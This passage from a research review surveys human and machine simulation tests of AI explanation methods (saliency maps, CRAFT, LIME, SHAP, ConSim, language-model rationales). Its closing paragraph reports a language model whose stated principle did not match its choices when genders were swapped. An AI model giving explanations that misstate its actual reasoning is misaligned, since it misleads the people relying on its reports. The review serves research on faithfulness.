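Colin and colleagues looked for a property that might distinguish the fox maps from the others. They first compared faithfulness, measured by deletion scores. The fox maps scored no worse than the rest, and on the other two tasks some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Two other faithfulness measures predicted usefulness no better.

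Faithfulness may still matter. Baer and colleagues point out that heatmaps from different methods also differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity, and any of these could hide an effect of faithfulness. When they varied only the accuracy of a heatmap, less accurate heatmaps made people worse at predicting the output.

Colin and colleagues then examined visual complexity, since a map may be faithful but too cluttered to read. They estimated complexity by compressing each map as a JPEG, because simpler pictures compress further. For the husky photographs, the simplest maps were the most useful. The results for leaves were inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so clutter can't explain why they failed.

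The best predictor of usefulness was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. For each method, Colin and colleagues cut out the areas it marked as most important and compared those from one class with those from the other using LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of visual similarity. Average similarity was 0.29 for huskies and wolves, 0.34 for leaves and 0.39 for foxes. Average usefulness fell as similarity rose, from 1.17 for huskies and wolves to 1.10 for leaves and 0.95 for foxes.

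Their interpretation is that a saliency map shows which part of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of that part matter. If the map marks the ground, and the ground is snow in one picture and grass in another, the reader can infer that the classifier is using that difference. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, their shape or the fur inside them. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, also criticize saliency maps because people may know where to focus without understanding why the region is relevant.

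Across the 18 combinations of method and task, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and usefulness, but most of this comes from differences between only three tasks. If the two were unrelated, the task averages would still fall in this order by chance one time in six. The tasks also used different classifiers and different kinds of image, so many other properties could produce the same ranking.

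Within each task, where similarity can't reflect those differences, the correlation is −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes, with only six methods in each case. The strong husky correlation has another possible explanation. A map that highlights fur instead of the background will mark similar-looking patches in both classes, so a high similarity score may mean only that the map doesn't show what the classifier uses.

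Colin and colleagues also suggest that saliency maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. Integrated gradients on leaves is a counterexample. Its similarity score of 0.411 is slightly higher than that of any fox map, yet it raised accuracy by a significant 8 points.

The fox classifier may also be hard to learn with any kind of help. Without explanations, people's accuracy on leaves rose from 70% in the first round to 79% in the third, so the examples alone taught them something. On foxes, it was 59% in both rounds. Perhaps the network doesn't separate the two species in a way simple enough for people to learn from 15 pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the experimenters, allows for two possibilities: attribution methods may reveal too little, or the networks themselves may need to reason more like people.

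### Adding the "what"

If missing "what" information is the problem, explanations that supply it should help most where saliency maps failed. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the same three tasks with an explanation built from concepts, which are visual patterns that a network responds to in many images.

CRAFT cuts many small crops from images that the classifier assigns to one class and records the network's internal activity for each crop. It then breaks this activity down into a small set of recurring patterns, or concepts, and illustrates each one with the crops that activate it most. It measures a concept's importance by varying its strength inside the network and checking how much the output changes. It can also mark where each concept appears in a particular image. In one example, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary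 heatmap highlights part of the picture, while CRAFT links the output to two concepts that look like dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method for each task | 1.34 (+20.9) | 1.13 (+9.8) | 1.00 (+0.1) |
| ACE, an older concept method | 1.15 (+9.4) | 1.05 (+3.4) | 0.78 (−12.9) |
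| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 (+23.2) | 1.12 (+9.4) | 0.88 (−7.2) |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 (+32.9) | 1.15 (+10.9) | 0.87 (−7.8) |

With CRAFT, people reached 94% accuracy on huskies and wolves. On leaves, it was barely ahead of the best saliency maps. On foxes, where "what" information should have mattered most, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanations. This counts against the idea that saliency maps failed on foxes only because they lacked "what" information, but it doesn't refute it, because a crop of a fox's ear may not show which property of the ear matters.

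The results fit the recurrence idea better. A concept applies to many images of a class, so concepts work somewhat like the columns of a table. On huskies and leaves, the concepts-only group did about as well as the groups with the best saliency maps, even though it saw no explanations of individual photographs.

The scores for the baseline and the saliency maps are identical to those from 2021, so Fel and colleagues evidently compared their new participants with the earlier ones. Colin and colleagues designed their test to allow this, but people recruited at different times may differ in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Such differences could hardly explain the 33-point advantage on huskies, but they might explain the small advantage on leaves.

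*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that people struggle to recognise concepts in images when an explanation uses too many, and that they prefer explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

Feature visualisation is another way to show "what". A program generates an artificial image that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which produces more natural-looking images than earlier methods, and tested it on 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and had to choose the copy that a class unit, such as the one for "peacock", would respond to more strongly. Both versions of MACO beat a control group that saw no visualisations, while an older method from 2017 did not. For one version, the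 advantage was 0.69 in log-odds (standard error 0.13), which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 75%.

But the control group saw a blank space where the others saw pictures. If nothing else on the screen identified the class, the pictures may have helped mainly by showing that the unit stood for peacocks, and the word "peacock" might have worked just as well. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) cites two 2021 studies in which people predicted a unit's responses better from real photographs that activated it than from feature visualisations.

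Human tests of concept explanations for text are harder to interpret. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news items on their own, then predicted a model's output while seeing an explanation. The explanation listed how much each concept counted towards each class, so people could read the likely output directly from it. The models were also right on 80% to 90% of the items, so guessing the true label was a good strategy. Some other recent tests, such as ConSim by Poché and colleagues, use language models instead of people.

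Several newer image studies do not measure simulation. The 58 participants in *ConEx* (2026) matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts they recognised. Zhang and colleagues turned explanations into line drawings and tested how quickly people could work out the predicted label from them. That is a reasonable test of whether a drawing is clear, but in a simulation test, getting the label from the explanation would count as leakage.

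Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured simulation accuracy in a pilot study with 33 people and photographs of birds. Their classifier processes each part of a bird separately. Its explanations show how much each part contributed to the prediction, next to the same part in training images of the predicted species. People predicted the classifier's output 51.5% of the time with these explanations and 38.4% of the time with Grad-CAM. All the reported percentages fit 99 answers per method, or three per person, so the 13-point advantage would amount to 13 answers. Treating those answers as independent gives an interval from about −1 to 27 points. The study reports no scores for people without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind produced a gain.

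## What people rely on when they answer

Even when an explanation is faithful and relevant, people in a simulation test have easier ways to answer. They can rely on examples they have seen of the model's outputs and, usually, on their own opinion about the right label.

In several studies, people probably learned more from the examples than from the explanations, though this is partly an inference. In a 2020 study, saliency maps greatly changed which features people mentioned but raised their accuracy by only about 6 points. Other experiments show that people overestimate how often models are right, forget rules they have just read, and can do worse when shown eight coefficients than when shown none.

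### Cats, horses and heatmaps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. Everyone answered questions about the same 14 photographs, seven for each animal. They received £8, plus 50p for every correct answer.

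For each question, people could look at 12 similar photographs along with the network's outputs. In six, the network had correctly detected the animal, in three it had missed it, and in three it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's score for a label and traces it back through the layers to the pixels. Nobody saw a map for the photograph in the question, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

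People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1% (p = .045). The 95% interval for this 5.6-point gain, calculated from the group sizes and standard deviations, is about 0 to 11 points. On a 14-question test, the gain is less than one extra correct answer. Half of each group also saw bar charts of the network's highest scores for the examples, but the charts made no significant difference. Neither the maps nor the charts changed how confident people felt.

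People evidently paid attention to the maps, but this did little to improve their predictions. For each photograph, participants listed features they thought the network responded to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted these into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur and outline, and general attributes, such as background, colour and image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without them. Whether people had maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in this share, but only 6% of the variation in accuracy.

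Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why saliency maps gave only small gains. Someone who learns from a map that legs matter still doesn't know how much the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or how to recognise the relevant pattern from another angle. The network may also respond to lighting or contrast, which a map can't highlight because they belong to the whole picture. The maps may even have drawn people's attention away from these attributes.

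Maps were least useful for the examples in which the network had missed the animal. A map can mark the pixels that support the label "horse", but it cannot mark missing evidence, and the maps for missed animals usually highlighted very little. To work out why the network had missed a horse, people had to study the photograph and compare it with the other examples. For these three examples out of 12, people with maps therefore had little more to go on than people without them. Nobody recorded which examples participants used, so their reliance on the photographs is an inference from how little else they had.

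Most of the gain probably came from missed animals. Averaged over everyone, accuracy was 79.4% for correct detections, 46.9% for false alarms and 36.7% for missed animals. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures of 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals, without explaining the difference. These are probably for the group with maps, because together with about 80% for correct detections they average out to 60.7%. If so, people without maps scored about 45% on false alarms and 30% on missed animals.

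That is surprising because the maps for missed animals showed so little. Perhaps people learned from the other maps which features the network needed to recognize an animal, and noticed when a new photograph lacked them. But only four of the 14 questions involved a missed animal, so one or two photographs could have produced this result.

### People's own view of the right answer

Participants predicted that the network would classify 67.3% of the photographs correctly, but it classified only 42.9% correctly. Its accuracy was low because the photographs chosen for the test included six that it got right and eight that it got wrong. Participants had good reason to expect a trained network to do better, but this expectation would have lowered their scores. They did well when the network was right and worse than a coin toss when it was wrong, as we would expect if they looked for the animal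 themselves and assumed that the network would see it too.

Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, because they did not fully balance the order of the questions and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal. Without such photographs, the network reported an animal in ten of the 14, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, more than either group.

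*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how strongly people's own opinions influence their answers compared with an explanation. The researchers asked 242 people online to judge from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw an AI's prediction and which of the two features it had supposedly relied on. The researchers made up both the prediction and the explanation to vary them independently.

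Seventy participants said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI.

| AI's prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their beliefs (a young person with a master's degree earns more than $50,000) | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Contradicts their beliefs (the same person earns less) | 22.1% | 25.0% |

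People's existing beliefs influenced their answers far more than the explanation did. Agreement with the AI changed by 59 to 69 points depending on whether its prediction fitted those beliefs, but by only 3 to 7 points when the highlighted feature was changed. When the researchers renamed the features "feature A" and "feature B" for another group, average agreement rose from 54.3% to 70.6%, presumably because people had little else to base their answers on. These participants were judging incomes with the AI's prediction in view, so their agreement doesn't measure how accurately they could simulate the AI.

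In principle, people can predict a model's output without having any opinion about the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove this within a formal framework and illustrate it with an alien who knows no human language. If the word "basketball" is highlighted whenever a model files an article under sport, the alien can learn that this string of letters goes with that label. The alien can then better predict the model's outputs, but still can't judge whether they are correct. The proof concerns what a perfectly rational reader could learn, whereas real readers know what "basketball" means and have to set aside their own view of where the article belongs.

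Opinions also affect how people interpret an explanation. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether a visual question answering model would answer questions about photographs correctly. People were right 57.2% of the time without explanations and 56.9% with attention maps, which highlight the parts of the photograph the model weighted most.

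People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the photograph that was relevant to the question. This didn't work with these maps. Ray and colleagues compared them with records of where other people had looked to answer the same questions, and found an average correlation of 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one case, the model gave most weight to the truck in the picture, as a person would, but misclassified the dump truck as a pickup.

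Ray and colleagues then added "error maps" from a second network trained to predict the first one's mistakes, and people's accuracy rose to about 60%. They describe the benefit as a 30% improvement, but it is only about 3 percentage points. With one version, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% when the model was wrong but fell from 64% to 60% when it was right, so part of the effect was that people expected failure more often.

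People also read things into explanations that aren't there. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on explanations of two simple models that predict the risk of a disease. The explanations were faithful by design, because the researchers could check them against the models' structure. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but gave no information about the other.

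One explanation was a bar chart that ranked health measurements by their importance to the model. On average, 68% of people correctly judged a statement about the ranking. The other statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was that this is impossible to infer, because the chart doesn't show whether each measurement raises or lowers the risk. The regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report imply that only about 20% of people gave that answer, less than the one third expected from random guessing among the three options.

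Results were similar for a chart of how the output changes with two measurements. It was the easiest explanation to understand, with 85% correct on what it showed, but only about a quarter of people recognised what it left out. Across the explanations, people who read too much into them were more confident than those who recognised their limits.

These participants didn't take a simulation test, but people taking one could easily make the same mistake. Someone who assumes that a long bar for BMI means "higher BMI, higher risk" is relying on general knowledge for the direction. If the model works differently, they will predict the wrong output while believing that they are following the explanation.

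### Remembering an explanation and reading it

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the explained examples when they had to answer without them. *Rules or Weights?* measured how much this kind of forgetting can hurt performance by testing the same people both with an explanation on the screen and from memory.

The study used two neural networks, one that rated wines as low or high quality and one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each used six measurements, such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's width. The researchers called the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" to limit the influence of what people already knew about wine and mushrooms. The two global explanations were a list of weights and a small decision tree, which leads to an output through a series of questions such as whether alcohol is above 11%.

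The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked, to find out how people use these explanations. Some students who had weights multiplied each measurement by its weight and roughly added up the results, ignoring small contributions. Others skipped the arithmetic and instead remembered which measurements counted towards each type, then checked whether the bars showing those measurements looked high or low. Students with a tree followed its branches, or tried to remember them when the tree was hidden. One misremembered a threshold and compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

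The students also did a counterfactual task, in which they had to change one measurement just enough to flip the output. Some worked backwards through the arithmetic, some moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds, and some repeated an earlier change, which is quick but may not suit the new case.

The main experiment had 340 participants and about 27,600 trials. Each person did 40 forward trials, learning the network's output after each one, and then 40 counterfactual trials without feedback. One group saw weights, another saw trees, and a third saw a random mixture of the two.

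People predicted the network's output correctly on 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials when the tree was on the screen, and on 63.9% of both when they had to remember it. The researchers had chosen items on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. People scored 11 to 15 points below that with the tree in front of them, and another 11 to 15 points lower from memory. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people given weights.

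The researchers built a computer model of their participants, called CoXAM, to explain such differences. It treats every weight, threshold and branch as a separate memory, whose strength depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

strength = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − mismatches + noise

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use, and mismatches measure how poorly the memory fits what the person is trying to recall. The person retrieves the memory only if its strength is above a threshold, which varies from person to person.

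A tree is hard to follow from memory because each step depends on the one before. To follow three levels, a person has to recall three measurements and three thresholds. If, for illustration, they had a 90% chance of recalling each item, independently of the others, they would recall all six only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. A wrong turn near the top can lead to the wrong output even if the person remembers the rest. With a list of weights, someone who forgets one can still add up the others.

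Whether weights or a tree worked better depended on the data. For wine, people with weights scored 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for people with trees. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree scored 78.7%, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. The researchers suggest that weights suit wine because its measurements have a more linear relationship with the output than the mushroom data do. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Differences in faithfulness can't explain these results, because both kinds of explanation agreed with the network equally often on the chosen items.

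The counterfactual task was harder. People had to reason backwards, choosing both a measurement and a large enough change. For wine, they flipped the output in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with trees. For mushrooms, the two formats did not differ significantly. Nobody recorded participants' strategies in the main experiment, but CoXAM estimates that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. This strategy was quick but the least accurate.

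CoXAM chooses between strategies by weighing the chance of being right against the time needed:

value = chance of a correct answer − cost per second × seconds needed

Simulated people who saw both formats favored following the tree, which took about 9 seconds, over judging the weights by eye, which took about 11. They did so even for wine, where judging by eye was slightly more accurate. If real people make the same trade-off, they may understand part of an explanation but not use it because it isn't worth the effort.

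Every group in the experiment saw explanations at some point, so the trials from memory are not a no-explanation baseline. The difference of 11 to 15 points for trees is how much worse people did when they had to remember the explanation instead of reading it. The same applies to the 11-point difference given earlier for people who checked one attribute after another. That figure must be CoXAM's estimate.

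Hase and Bansal's participants had much more to remember, because they studied 16 separate local explanations. People in *Rules or Weights?* learned one tree, one list of up to six weights, or one of each, and they had 40 rounds of feedback. Forgetting could help explain why the average gain in Hase and Bansal's study was smaller in the forward test than in the counterfactual test, if that difference is real. Forgetting is probably not the whole problem, because Colin and colleagues let people look back at their examples and still found no benefit from saliency maps on the fox photographs.

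### Two coefficients or eight

Keeping the explanation on the screen means people don't have to remember it, but they can still struggle if there is too much to take in. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate a model's price predictions for New York apartments. The model outputs a price instead of a class, so the researchers measured people's errors in dollars.

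The study had four main groups of about 250 people each. Two groups worked with a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other two with a model that used eight features. Within each pair, one group saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the other did not. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and first studied ten apartments with the model's predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

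The coefficients were a perfectly faithful explanation, and anyone who saw them could calculate the exact prediction. People who saw two coefficients had the smallest errors of the four groups, but people who saw eight had the largest, even larger than the errors of people who saw no coefficients.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison for the group shown eight coefficients, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. They compared this group with the other three combined, which makes it look worse because those three included the successful group shown two coefficients. If the groups were equal in size and equally variable, separating them using the published statistics still leaves people shown eight coefficients about four standard errors behind people shown none in both experiments.

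The researchers suspect information overload, and another of their results supports this. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. When people estimated the price themselves, those who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost eliminated the difference, which suggests that the people who saw the coefficients had been too busy with the numbers to notice the extra bathrooms.

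More detail isn't always harmful. *Rules or Weights?* compared lists of three weights with lists of six, and two-level trees with three-level ones, and found no significant effect of complexity. Its participants had more practice than those in the apartment study and only had to choose between two types, whereas predicting an exact price requires the whole sum. Even so, the apartment results make it less surprising that the Composite explanations in the 2020 experiment did not clearly help.

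### How much the examples already teach

In the apartment experiments, the people who saw no coefficients had only examples to learn from, as did the no-explanation groups in several other studies. Their results show how much people can learn from examples alone.

In the visual question answering study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, feedback on examples raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's exact answer by 30 points, but explanations did not significantly improve it. Much of what people learned was about the model's habits. For "Is it raining?", it often answered "no" whatever the picture showed. For "What time is it?", it gave answers such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. When asked how many people were in a picture, it couldn't count them accurately and based its answer on the general layout of the scene.

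People can learn these habits by watching the model's answers, but a heatmap of one photograph doesn't show them. Explanations can also lead people to see patterns that don't exist. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

The 2020 experiment looks similar. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants already scored about 20 points more in the forward test than they would have by guessing the true label, and explanations added almost nothing. Those 20 points may not all come from the examples participants had seen. Nobody tested them before they saw any examples, and some of the points may come from items that people and the network misjudged in the same way.

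So in the question-answering study, and probably in the 2020 experiment, people learned more from the examples than from the explanations. But the examples didn't teach them everything. People reached only 51% and 70%, and other studies show that an explanation can improve on examples alone. Grad-CAM maps added about 20 points on the husky and wolf photographs, and two visible coefficients helped a great deal in the apartment experiments. In both cases, the explanation showed people one or two things that they had not fully learned from the examples and could easily check in every new case.

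Some explanations may contain information that people can't extract. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained two programs to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program that used the question and the photograph was right 65% of the time, and the one that used Grad-CAM maps instead of the photograph was right 73% of the time. The same kind of map did not significantly help people. But the programs learned from two-thirds of a large dataset, and a person who practises on 50 photographs is much less likely to find a subtle pattern.

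Explanations also take time to read, and people could spend that time on more examples. In a rough comparison from Colin and colleagues' experiment with leaf photographs, ten more examples without explanations raised people's accuracy by 9 points, about as much as the best saliency maps did.

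## Tests with machine readers in place of people

Some researchers replace the participants in a simulation test with machine readers, which are trained programs or language models. This can help show whether explanations lacked useful information or people failed to use it. If a program learns to predict the classifier's outputs from a set of explanations and people don't, the explanations contained useful information that people missed. If the program fails too, the explanations probably lacked that information.

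A program's success or failure at simulating a classifier is not enough to judge an explanation. The program can succeed because the explanation reveals the answer, which is called leakage, or fail because it had too few examples or relied on prior knowledge of the task. All of these problems have occurred in published experiments. A small network trained from scratch gained much more from some explanations than people did, partly because of leakage. Language models gained only 1 to 3 percentage points from the most helpful explanations of text classifiers. They gained more from explanations that other language models wrote in words, but such explanations raised people's accuracy by only 2 points.

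### A small network trained on explanations

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals, a method for screening explanations before a human study. They train a separate small neural network, the agent, for each kind of explanation. In their forward test, the agent learned to predict a classifier's output for a record from the Adult census table, given the record and an explanation of that output. It trained on between 16 and 1,000 records and then predicted the output for 250 new ones. Another agent saw only the records.

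| Explanation | Agent, 16 training records | Agent, 1,000 training records | People in the 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, full output | 94.2% | 100.0% | 81.9% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 96.3% | not tested |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| SHAP | 94.5% | 99.3% | not tested |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The agent did best with LIME, followed by Anchors and then no explanation, and so did Hase and Bansal's participants. Chen and colleagues take this match as support for their method, but it is weak evidence because two rankings of three conditions match by chance one time in six. The 6-point difference between LIME and Anchors in the human results is also well within the margin of error (p is about .3). The comparison leaves out the three other methods from 2020 on the grounds that none did better than LIME and Anchors, although decision-boundary explanations had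 a slightly larger gain than Anchors on these records.

The agent's ranking also depends on leakage, and mostly stops matching the human ranking without it. The full LIME output includes the weighted sum and LIME's own prediction for the record, so the agent only had to learn to copy that prediction. With the weights alone, the agent did worse than with Anchors after 16, 32 and 100 training records, and better only after 1,000.

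In the forward test, Hase and Bansal's participants had to rely on their memory of other explained records, whereas the agent always saw an explanation of the record it was predicting. (The human scores in the table also include the counterfactual test.) The agent's high scores show that a LIME explanation nearly determines the output it explains, which is what LIME is designed to do. They don't show whether the explanations contained useful information about other records that people overlooked.

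Another SimEvals experiment gives clearer evidence because people and agents did the same task. Both were given the height and length of a piece of furniture and a model's price for it, and had to say whether the price would rise if the piece were longer. Every piece had its own pricing model, so nobody could learn a general rule about length. Twenty people in each condition practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more, with the explanations visible throughout.

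| Explanation | Agent, 16 training items | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

LIME's weight for length approximates how the price changes as length increases, so its sign gives the answer. A positive SHAP score for length doesn't mean more length would raise the price, as the example of the applicant's savings showed. The SHAP scores lacked the useful information, and both the agent and people failed with them. Many people also failed to find the answer with LIME, although they needed only the sign of a single number. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 28 points, which suggests that some people discovered the rule and others kept guessing.

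The score also depends on the choice of program. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with a program based on decision trees, the new program scored 48% with LIME after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who had tried only the tree-based program with 16 examples would have concluded that LIME explanations contained nothing useful. Chen and colleagues recommend paying attention only to large differences between explanations, and they don't use a program's score to predict how well people will do.

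### Simulating the qualities of an explanation

If LIME wins such a comparison, it is still unclear which of its qualities helped. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared qualities instead of methods. Its system, XAIsim2real, builds feature attributions that are as faithful as possible, with or without two further requirements, sparsity (most weights are zero) and robustness (similar inputs get similar explanations).

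The machine reader in this system is deliberately limited. It is a decision tree with at most two levels, and it receives numbers rounded to one significant figure. One version adds up only the two largest contributions to an output, to imitate people who don't have the patience to add them all.

In the simulations, faithfulness mattered most for forward questions and robustness for counterfactual ones. How much sparsity mattered depended on how much of the sum the reader could handle. Nofshin and colleagues then tested these predictions on people and found the same pattern.

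One of their artificial models shows why the two kinds of question need different explanations. Its output rises overall as the input increases, but with small waves. On the downward side of a wave, a faithful weight is negative, because a slight increase in the input lowers the output. A robust weight is positive, because it reflects the upward trend. The robust weight is more useful for answering a question about a larger change, even though it is less faithful at that point. A single explanation may therefore not work equally well for both halves of a test like Hase and Bansal's.

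The forward result has the same limitation as the SimEvals result. The reader saw an explanation of the test input itself, and one version also received the completed weighted sum, so a faithful explanation almost gave away the answer. Nofshin and colleagues also wrote the models' formulas themselves and chose ones for which the qualities conflict. The qualities may conflict less sharply in trained classifiers. The simulated readers were best at predicting the decisions of the most successful participants, so they may not accurately represent people who struggle.

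### Language models that answer from the text

A network trained from scratch has no task prior, meaning that all its information about incomes or furniture comes from the training examples. A language model can classify a film review without any such examples.

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues examined what this does to a simulation test by repeating and extending the 2025 ConSim experiments. In the ConSim protocol, a language model receives 20 texts with a classifier's outputs and then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. Explanations accompany only the first 20.

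ConSim covered only concept explanations, which for text are lists of typical words. Poché and colleagues added word attributions, such as LIME's, and rationales, which are short justifications written by a small language model. They used six datasets of reviews, news, emotional messages and biographies labelled by occupation. Four language models served as readers. Each score they analysed combined 100 predictions.

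Three of the four readers averaged between 64% and 68% simulation accuracy, with or without explanations. Concepts generally added 1 to 3 points. LIME's attributions significantly helped only one of the three, and rationales did not reliably help any of them. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, was the weakest of the group and did worse with most explanations than without them. The choice of attribution method made little difference. LIME ranked first among ten methods, but its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 points, and none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was significant.

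The researchers tested how well the machine readers could do without explanations by giving them only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or outputs. The readers still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, where always giving the true label would score 0.5.

The readers could not have learned from these instructions how this particular classifier behaves. They must have classified the texts themselves and often made the same mistakes as the classifier. For example, both might label a surgeon's biography as a physician's if it mainly describes general hospital work. Balancing doesn't prevent these shared mistakes, so a reader can appear well informed about a classifier whose predictions it has never seen.

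On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the shortcut had the opposite effect on the score. The readers plainly judged the reviews themselves and ignored how the classifier behaved. They gave the true label nearly every time, whatever the instructions contained, and so matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews.

Under any two versions of the instructions, including the one with only class names, a reader gave the same answer to between 77% and 90% of texts on average. The content of the explanations also made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method described dentists with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave only a list of academic words that counted against "dentist". Readers averaged 71.2% accuracy with both.

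Telling the machine reader to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the reader would otherwise disagree, generally lowered the reader's accuracy. Explanations helped most on messages with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where classifying the text directly works less well.

The obvious remedy is to hide the class names, as ConSim had done with labels such as "Class 0". A reader that doesn't know which class each label stands for can't answer just by classifying the text. But the explanation can reveal which class a label stands for. If the words "Dentistry" and "teeth" count towards Class 0, the reader can work out that Class 0 means dentist and go back to classifying the biographies itself.

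Poché and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately empty explanation that used the class names as concepts. For example, it attributed the prediction "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon". When the class names were visible, this explanation changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points. When the names were hidden, it raised accuracy by 13.8 points and beat every real concept method, the best of them by 2.2 points. The explanation contained no information about how the classifier works, so this gain came from leakage. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, since related words reveal the same information.

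The results do not show why the real explanations added so little. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the readers may have ignored them because classifying the text was easier. Poché and colleagues favor the second possibility because the pattern was similar for three kinds of explanation and three readers, but they say they have not shown that the readers ignored the explanations. They also cannot rule out that each kind failed for its own reason. They tested models with at most 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, on tasks the models had probably seen in training, so larger models might behave differently.

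This shortcut resembles the one people seem to take when they judge a photograph or review for themselves. The resemblance makes it more plausible that people take the shortcut, but it isn't evidence about people, who could produce the same scores for different reasons. A language model doesn't get bored or lose track of the examples it has just studied, and it may have seen the test reviews before.

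### Explanations in words

LIME weights and lists of concepts are awkward to read, so explanations in ordinary sentences might do better. Language models can write such explanations of their own answers, and several studies in 2026 tested whether these explanations help a reader predict the model's next answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five language models then acted as readers. Each saw a question and a model's answer, and predicted that model's answer for a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets, including census records like those in the 2020 experiment.

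Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80%, for instance, removes a third of the errors. By this measure, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation could raise accuracy just by teaching the reader about heart disease. To test for this, the researchers also used explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, so a model's own explanations contained some information specific to that model.

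The explanations could also mislead readers. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

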